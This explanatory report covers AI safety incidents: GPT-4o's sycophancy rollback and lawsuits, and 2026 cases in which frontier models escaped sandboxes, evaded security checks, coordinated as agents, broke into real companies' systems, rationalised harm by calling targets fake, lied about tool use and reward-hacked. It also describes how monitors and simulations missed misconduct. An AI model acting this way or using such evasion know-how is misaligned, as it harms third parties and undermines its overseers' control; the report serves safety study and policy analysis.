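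OpenAI shapes a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed the model's memory of past conversations and its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

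A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.95. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are 0.9 − 0.4*w* for the frank answer and 0.7 + 0.25*w* for the flattering one. Training then favours the flattering answer once *w* exceeds about 0.31. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its own. But its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributes the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback.

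OpenAI then tested the new version offline by running it on prepared questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the offline tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. Some expert testers who talked to the model found that it "felt" slightly off, mainly in its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

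A small number of users also tried the update and seemed to like it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back because of the testers' unease, even though the measurements were favourable. The company launched the update, largely because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

The user trial was very unlikely to catch the fault because it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and how much people used the model. People often enjoy flattery, so a flattering model scores well on all three. A trial with a hundred times as many users would have measured approval more precisely but still not have shown whether the model was harmful. Guerreiro and colleagues' case for small trials therefore holds only if the developer measures the harm.

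The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT's flattery, and VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions and destructive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and received them. OpenAI's staff could have run the same test before the launch.

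By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, on a service with 500 million weekly users. It is an impressive demonstration that a company can withdraw a hosted model. The withdrawal worked because the flattery was crude enough for people to notice and share.

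### Sycophancy was already measurable

Researchers had measured sycophancy well before the update. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (December 2022), Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a short biography of an imaginary user with known opinions, asked a question on which people disagree, and checked whether the answer matched the user's view. On questions about philosophy and AI research, the largest models agreed with the user more than 90% of the time.

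In October 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma and colleagues, found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants. The paper also examined the human ratings that developers use in training. Raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. OpenAI's account of April 2025 describes much the same mechanism.

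OpenAI also knew about the danger. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy. The company admits that it had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its process for approving releases.

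The older tests might not have caught everything, because they measured agreement about facts and opinions, whereas the updated GPT-4o also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. But a test can be useful without covering every form of a fault, and even a basic one might have given the uneasy testers a score to weigh against the favourable trial.

### Suicides, delusions and the courts

After OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o, people said that ordinary versions of ChatGPT had harmed them too. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the update. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In November two legal groups filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to the Japanese incident tracker Remember Who Did What, the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too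 early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative.

Around the start of February 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated the Californian cases against OpenAI so they could share evidence and rulings. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12 cases, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. Five of the eight cases discussed in the motion for coordination concern the deaths of users aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In April, a federal judge refused to halt a separate suit over a man who killed his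 mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

The number of suits has since grown to dozens. Florida's government sued OpenAI in June 2026, and British Columbia's did in September. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes the suits that the attorneys general of eight American states filed on October 14. They argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave them dangerous medical advice and helped some of them plan violence. OpenAI replied that its protections for young people are among the best in the industry and that no system can be perfect. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August.

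Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups behind the November suits, announced three more suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after about three months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawyers say he had no history of mental health problems and that the chatbot led him into philosophical discussions that convinced him life was suffering. The other two plaintiffs say months of use brought on psychosis, from which they are recovering.

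These are allegations, and the rulings on coordination and on the federal case decided procedural questions, not whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death. Even if the plaintiffs prove every claim, lawsuits cannot measure how common such harm is, because they begin with people who were hurt and found a lawyer. The suits may well reveal OpenAI's internal records, as Dickinson and Frazier hope litigation will. But the first of them came 15 months after GPT-4o's release, and by then several people had died.

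### More than a million users a week

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) contains the company's first published estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time (Çelebi, 2025, *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*).

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people at 800 million users |
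|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so adding their numbers together would count some people more than once. The numbers are also uncertain, because a detector that was wrong about one user in 2,000 would mistakenly flag 400,000 people a week. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change substantially.

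The table counts people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been suicidal or psychotic without it, and some may have found it helpful. To learn what effect the chatbot has, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who used a different version or none. As with alcohol, wide use alone does not provide that comparison.

OpenAI has better evidence about how its models respond. In September 2025 it began testing a system that moves sensitive conversations to models better suited to them, according to its head of ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025). On October 3 it updated the default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. It estimates that answers falling short of its standards then became 65% to 80% less common in real traffic, depending on the subject. Outsiders don't know how common such answers were before, so they can't work out how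 many people still receive them.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable answers in tests rose between the August and October versions of the model, from 27% to 93% on conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and from 51% to 98% on emotional reliance. Part of this improvement comes from how OpenAI built the tests. It chose cases that its existing models handled badly, so almost any changed model would have done better on them. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement of 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers, and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. heise's *ChatGPT* found it unclear why OpenAI had switched to GPT-4o for that comparison.

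The addendum also shows that neither test existed when OpenAI launched the August version, more than three months after the rollback. In its account of the April failure, the company had said that one of its biggest lessons was recognizing that people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

### Unknown, untested or uncounted

In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) write that many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems "only emerge after deployment", because people change their behaviour in response to a system and find uses for it that nobody intended. Both happened here. OpenAI says that people asked for personal advice much less often even a year before the update, so no test in 2024 could have measured a habit they had not yet formed.

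But people seem to have named the harms in both cases before they appeared. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, warned in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in a 2023 editorial that chatbots might produce delusions in people prone to psychosis. Public use revealed more specific details, such as that Bing's tone deteriorated after about 15 questions, or that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could sometimes make its flattery worse. Engineers need these details, but a regulator could have required tests for hostility, sycophancy and the encouragement of delusions without them.

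People had already named most of these harms, but the companies had not tested for them. Microsoft and OpenAI both directed much of their testing at users who were trying to make the model misbehave. An isolated teenager is not trying to do that and may never make a forbidden request. Tests for this kind of harm need a simulated user who is lonely or deluded and keeps talking for a long time. OpenAI now tests long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and has developed a way to predict a new model's behaviour from earlier conversations. Neither method requires the new model to be in public use, though the second depends on records of people using an older one.

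Measuring how often a rare reaction occurs, however, requires a large number of users. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a trial with 1,000 people would include fewer than one such person on average. Suppose an update raised that share by a fifth, to 0.084%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise within a week, a company would need about 620,000 users on the new version and as many on the old one. That is far more people than any laboratory could study, but the two groups together would make up less than 0.2% of ChatGPT's users. The new version would affect about 90 additional people in the trial, compared with 112,000 a week after a full release.

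A company as large as OpenAI can therefore count even rare reactions in a controlled deployment, if it looks for signs of illness as well as approval. Slow reactions are harder to detect, because a week-long trial would miss the decline over months that several plaintiffs describe. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a trial long enough to observe such a decline would often have outlasted the version it was testing.

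## Frontier models of 2026: risks found before public release

In 2026 several developers found serious faults in AI models that the public had not yet used, including some they never meant to release. The models worked as agents, often for hours at a time, and the trouble came more from what they did to finish a task than from what they told people. Tests and work by the developers' own staff revealed most of these faults, which counts against the claim that only public use can reveal AI's harms. But some of the tests harmed companies that had no part in them.

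### The model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had announced in May that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company allowed its staff limited, monitored use of the model, in effect a controlled deployment, and the model misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not caught.

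In one exercise, the model had to improve on a public benchmark for training small language models and report its results only on the company's chat system. It instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which ask participants to post their results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer, should have prevented this, but the model found a weakness in it after about an hour. Earlier models had given up at that point. On another task, the model deliberately evaded a security check while trying to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. OpenAI paused access to the model.

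Tests of short tasks can miss such behaviour for two reasons. First, small risks add up over a long task. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing a boundary at each step, it would do so in about 2% of tasks with 20 steps and 86% of tasks with 2,000. A tester could still estimate that risk by running enough short tasks. Second, models take some actions only after the obvious approaches have failed. If a model needs an hour to find a way out of its sandbox, ten-minute tests will not reveal the problem, however many the tester runs.

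OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering their instructions in long runs. Many of the usual controls check one action at a time, which made this harder to catch. Each action can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something the user would never have approved.

OpenAI used the failures to build new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole task as it unfolds and can pause it. It then replayed a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and has reported no serious evasion in the several weeks since. The replay is only modest evidence that the safeguards work, because OpenAI designed them in response to these same failures.

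OpenAI took the episode as support for iterative deployment, because "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". That is probably true, but the episode supports only the moderate claim, because all the users worked for the company. The escape to GitHub happened during an internal evaluation, so a long enough test revealed it.

The GitHub post also had effects that OpenAI could not reverse, even though the model had no outside users. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Nobody was harmed, and the benchmark may have benefited.

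### Tests that broke into other companies

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on July 20, 2026. The same day, its investigators connected OpenAI models to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face had announced four days earlier that an AI agent had got into its systems.

The models had been taking a test of hacking ability. Developers run such tests to find out how dangerous a model could be, so they test it without many of the safeguards in customers' versions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never intended to release did most of the damage. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on those 198 looked for answers elsewhere. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and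 obtained a limited amount of private data. Most had already obtained the correct answers by cheating but wrongly expected the grader to require more, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

OpenAI had assumed that the agents could not reach the internet or one another. It had tested the sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in it. They also began to share discoveries and divide up the work, which made the group more capable than any single agent. Some agents objected to what the others were doing and refused to take part.

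An internal team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the managers handling it did not grasp the significance of those messages, and the tests resumed after some repairs. The company had the evidence before it understood its meaning, as happened with the complaints from India about Bing's chatbot.

OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not use them during these tests. It calculates that they would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that a model could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when given the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get.

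OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, found among 141,006 test runs, of Claude models entering real organisations' systems. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in records its first search had missed. All four happened in exercises an outside partner had built, in which the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access and believed this itself, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with the partner.

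In the most damaging of the first three cases, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloading data in bulk and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it in less than an hour. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation and stopped once it concluded the target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task.

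Six of the 141,006 test runs caused the harm in the first three cases, so someone reading 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. People can learn from an accident only if somebody notices it, and in these cases that took a deliberate search months later.

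Developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents. Meta revealed one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and Google confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

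### When the laboratory is the dangerous place

These models were most dangerous while their developers were testing how dangerous they were. This partly reverses the expected order, in which risk to the public rises from research to controlled deployment to public operation. Anthropic found that the safeguards on its public products would have blocked the attacks, and OpenAI's hundredfold difference suggests much the same.

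A licence required only at release would have come too late in all these cases, and would never have applied to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The advice to keep a product in the laboratory until developers have fully tested it works only if the laboratory can contain it. The Centre for Future Generations' argument for intervening before development looks stronger here than it did for chatbots, because the harm came before any decision to release.

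Such tests do not always endanger the public. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as it intended. Somebody could have checked the connection beforehand or watched the runs live. OpenAI's problem was harder because it had checked its sandbox, but the models found flaws the checks had missed. As models get better at hacking, tests of hacking ability need stronger containment, and testers learn how strong it had to be only by running the test.

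OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it trained and tested smaller models, and that run was still on hold eight days after the announcement. OpenAI now monitors every test and every reinforcement-learning run in which one of its more capable models can use tools, which adds roughly a fifth to the computing power needed for that work. Staff are expected to stop a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

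Anthropic said that its most capable models would require no pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two companies had similar accidents within months of each other but made different decisions, and each was free to decide for itself.

### What Anthropic's checks had missed

Anthropic at first mainly blamed the faulty setup. Claude had repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the company took these statements largely at face value. In September, Anthropic revised that account after examining the first three incidents more closely. Its researchers restarted the Mythos 5 episode from various points and edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

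Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Both are alignment failures, meaning the model does not behave as its developers and users intend. Anthropic had described milder forms of both in earlier models, so it knew of this kind of fault but not how severe it could become. Its checks before release had not revealed the behaviour. They had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its limits.

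The company has since built simulated tests from the incidents. In one, the model faces a hacking exercise that it can solve only by going outside the permitted targets. In another, it does ordinary technical work that it cannot finish without leaving its sandbox. The table lists five of the models and the share of runs in which each misbehaved.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave its sandbox during ordinary technical work |
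|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A model's result on one test poorly predicts its result on the other. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking exercises. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of these five models in the hacking exercise and the highest in the sandbox test. In a third simulation, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack. Anthropic warns against relying heavily on the absolute rates, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in real work.

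In every run in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, it had stated that either its surroundings or the people in them were fake. This was correct in the simulation but false in the real incident. Testers cannot give the model a real victim, so it is hard for them to tell a model that attacks only what it has good reason to think is fake from one that will call anything fake in order to attack it. Anthropic's reruns of the real incident were informative because they started from a record of real events.

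Anthropic also had a chance to reduce the fault in training. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish. The other version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than the company had seen between past runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that removing the practice tasks was a mistake. OpenAI had made a similar choice with GPT-4o, when it let users' clear preference outweigh a faint warning from testers.

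### Restricting Mythos and Astra

Hacking ability is easier to establish in a laboratory than recklessness. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026 because of its skill at finding software flaws. Testers can measure that skill on their own copies of the software, without knowing who the users will be, and one success proves the model has it. The limited release also gave the chosen technology firms time to repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool, which is the benefit Gans describes in his model of a bank and an attacker.

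Anthropic has since divided the model into two products. Its November 9 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

The safeguards include classifiers that look for dangerous requests and actions. Anthropic ran the Fable 5 classifiers, an earlier version, on the first three of its summer incidents. They flagged more than 40% of the models' turns in each incident, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session. But a filter that stops attackers will also stop many defenders, because both look for flaws in software. Anthropic therefore sorts customers as well as models, much as Stout suggested.

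This arrangement deals with what a criminal could do with the model. It offers less protection against harm the model might cause by mistake while working for a legitimate user. When Mythos 5 attacked real systems, Anthropic and its testing partner were in charge, and both would have passed any identity check.

OpenAI classified its next model in a similar way. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that the company could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in Astra after internal tests. "Critical" is a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for dangerous abilities, which required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Failing to rule out the danger was enough to trigger this requirement, so OpenAI had in effect put the burden of proof on itself, as Tegmark wants the law to do.

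OpenAI began releasing the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks later. The company gave businesses access first so that they could repair vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). By then OpenAI had concluded that the model did cross the critical threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI had therefore identified a grave danger, limited access and begun to help defenders before the general public could use either model.

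These two cases are hard to reconcile with the view that nobody can tell a dangerous system from a safe one before release, but they do not show that testers can certify a model as safe. When a model fails at hacking in a test, it may lack the ability, or the tester may not have asked in the right way or given it enough time.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Compared with its predecessor, however, it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to continue without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

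Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the model had become more persistent, and the company had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model would go beyond the original request without asking for further directions. OpenAI had released a model with critical hacking ability and then withheld its successor because of how it behaved.

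These are much the same faults that had surprised OpenAI's staff in the long-running model, but this time tests caught them before release. OpenAI had changed its procedures in between. It made GPT-6 Astra pass an alignment evaluation before internal use and had been turning observed failures into new tests. The accidents earlier in the year plausibly helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. If so, real use contributed, but it was use of other models inside the company.

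Accidents had continued despite OpenAI's tougher procedures. A week before the announcement, the company had again paused training of its most advanced models. Beaumont reports that it did so after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation.

A defender of early release can fairly object that nobody knows whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have hurt anyone. The same objection applies to any test that blocks a product. A regulator will eventually see the harm from a dangerous model it approved, but it gets no evidence that a model it blocked was harmless. If it relied on tests alone, it might become steadily stricter without learning that it had gone too far.

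A small trial could provide some of the missing evidence, however, and caution caused only a short delay. The blogger thezvi reported the release of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned. OpenAI also compared GPT-6.1 Astra with a model already on sale, a less ambitious task than predicting its effect on society. Such a comparison can show that a new model is worse than the old one without establishing that the old one was safe.

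### Abilities and conduct

In 2026, developers identified dangerous abilities in Mythos and GPT-6 Astra without the public's help, which supports the advocates of advance testing. But the critics have a point too, because developers were much worse at predicting how models would behave. The long-running model's evasions, the cooperation among OpenAI's agents and the severity of Mythos 5's recklessness all surprised them, because each depended on circumstances that the earlier tests had not reproduced.

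The difference follows from what a tester needs to know. To measure an ability, the tester encourages the model to try as hard as it can and records the best result. To predict conduct, the tester must know which situations the model will meet and how it will behave in each, which is close to the knowledge that Howell thinks regulators lack. Anthropic agrees that nobody has yet worked out how to build tests that are representative of a model's behaviour in use. A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

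Even so, all of these faults could have been found without public release. Several hours of work, an impossible task or an open connection was enough to reveal them. A developer can supply the first two on purpose and use simulated networks for the third. Running a hundred long tasks in a well-isolated laboratory would be safer than discovering the same behaviour among millions of customers.

But these episodes are a biased sample, because they include only risks that somebody found before release and leave out those that internal tests missed. The work that exposed these risks was also largely technical. Engineers who test a model by asking it to write code or find security flaws are unlikely to discover how months of flattery affect a lonely teenager, however long the tests run.

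### What outsiders can check

Most of what is known about these episodes comes from the companies responsible. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for its decision but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A less cautious company might have released the model despite the same test results, and outsiders might never have learned of them.

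Three days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Helen Toner, director of a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called for "far more details" so that others could learn from it. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) describes growing pressure on the company to publish them.

She had good reason to ask, because the first accounts were more favourable to the companies than the later ones. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) described its tests as running in a "highly isolated environment" and credited its security team with discovering the unusual activity. Five weeks later, it reported that some of its staff had noticed warning signs in May. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but later admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.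 A regulator who relied on the first accounts would have fixed the network connections without addressing the models' behaviour.

Both companies corrected themselves in public and allowed outside investigation. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's models and published their own report. Anthropic released the full record of the Mythos 5 attack and agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. Such openness is much better than a press release, but it depends on the consent of the company under investigation.

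OpenAI itself has asked for some of that discretion to end. Writing on the company's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks. He supports legally requiring companies to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose protected systems a model enters without authorisation during development or testing. This would help victims who haven't noticed a break-in, but a company can report only the break-ins it has found, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the one from January.

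## OpenAI's Deployment Simulation: predicting behaviour from earlier use

Developers struggled in 2026 to predict how their models would behave because their tests did not reproduce the situations in which the models would be used. A company with a popular chatbot has records of millions of such situations from people's use of its previous model. OpenAI has used such records to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, and then compared the forecasts with what happened after release. The comparison gives a rough measure of how much of a model's behaviour in deployment a developer could have predicted.

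### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which has five steps.

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model. They cut each one off after a message from the user, which removes the old model's reply and everything that followed.
2. The new model reads what is left and writes its own reply.
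3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grading model checks each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

If the graders flag 30 replies in a sample of 100,000 as hateful, the forecast is 30 per 100,000. The simulated replies never reach a user, so a bad one does no harm.

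One of OpenAI's standard tests, called challenging prompts, consists of conversations that earlier models handled badly. It shows how a model responds to difficult requests, but not how often the model will misbehave in ordinary use, because it leaves out ordinary requests.

OpenAI published the study in June 2026. It covers about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and first removed identifying details. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of forbidden content, such as hate or encouraging delusions, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about a tool's results.

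### How good the forecasts were

In the study's best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for challenging prompts. Both figures cover only behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* lists the 92% among its key points but mentions this restriction only further down. The figures also cover only forbidden content, because the study had no challenging prompts for anything else. That leaves 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and challenging prompts got 7.

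Thirteen cases are too few to measure the simulation's accuracy precisely. If they were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 64% to almost 100%. Three of the six misses by challenging prompts concerned extremism, where every model had passed every test, so the prompts predicted no change. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and challenging prompts 9 times, neither much better than chance. When the researchers included all 20 behaviours, the simulation got 84% of the large changes right.

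Predicting how often a behaviour will occur is harder than predicting whether it will become more or less common. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7. The worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

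| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator | 11 | 2 | 35 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive, since the rate tripled almost exactly as predicted. The forecast for emotional reliance is worrying, because it predicted that GPT-5.4 would encourage unhealthy dependence slightly less often than GPT-5.2 did, and GPT-5.4 did so about two and a half times as often. The graders also count only replies, so even an accurate forecast would not have shown how many people became dependent on the chatbot.

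Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have worked about as well overall as the simulation. Both methods have a median error factor of about 1.5 in the published figures. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would do better, but their results did not support it. Many rates barely changed between the two models, and the simulation introduces some error even when nothing changes. The simulation was closer than the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. A developer most needs to know about those behaviours, but cannot tell beforehand which ones they will be.

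The researchers registered two sets of forecasts for GPT-5.4. They filed the first on March 6, 2026, before the model's release, and the second, from an improved simulation, on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. This tests the method fairly, because nobody could fit the forecasts to results they had not seen. But only the first set could have influenced the decision to release GPT-5.4, and it did not clearly beat either the no-change assumption or challenging prompts.

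Most of the largest errors came from flaws in the simulator. The researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again in the simulator. Any gap between the simulated and real rates of a behaviour had to come from the simulator, since the model and the messages were the same. They then had GPT-5.4 answer messages sent to GPT-5.2, which showed how much the change in messages mattered. With a perfect simulator, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can probably improve a simulator more easily than they can predict what people will ask.

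### Finding a fault nobody has listed

GPT-5.1 had a fault that OpenAI had not seen before. The model used its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and regards it as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. The researchers later ran their automated auditor on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that the auditor would have exposed the fault in time.

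OpenAI knows of no other significant new misconduct in the ChatGPT conversations it studied, so the auditor has one success in one attempt. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence, partly because calculator hacking was relatively common. They also ran the test when they already knew the answer. The method found calculator hacking in one model but forecast it badly in another, GPT-5.4, where the actual rate was 21 times the forecast, the largest error for that model.

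The check after release can also miss misconduct, because the researchers use the same graders before and after. If the graders don't recognise a kind of misconduct, it will be missing from both counts and the forecast will look accurate. The auditor is supposed to catch such cases, but it can miss some kinds too.

OpenAI measured a similar weakness in the monitor it used for GPT-5.5, which it released in April 2026. The monitor rates misconduct from 0 to 4, and staff mainly read the cases rated 3 or 4. OpenAI removed one category of misconduct at a time from the monitor's instructions, then gave it real examples from that category that deserved a 3. The monitor still rated 95% of them at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3. It would therefore have treated most cases of serious but unfamiliar misconduct as somewhat suspicious, but rated them too low for staff to usually read them.

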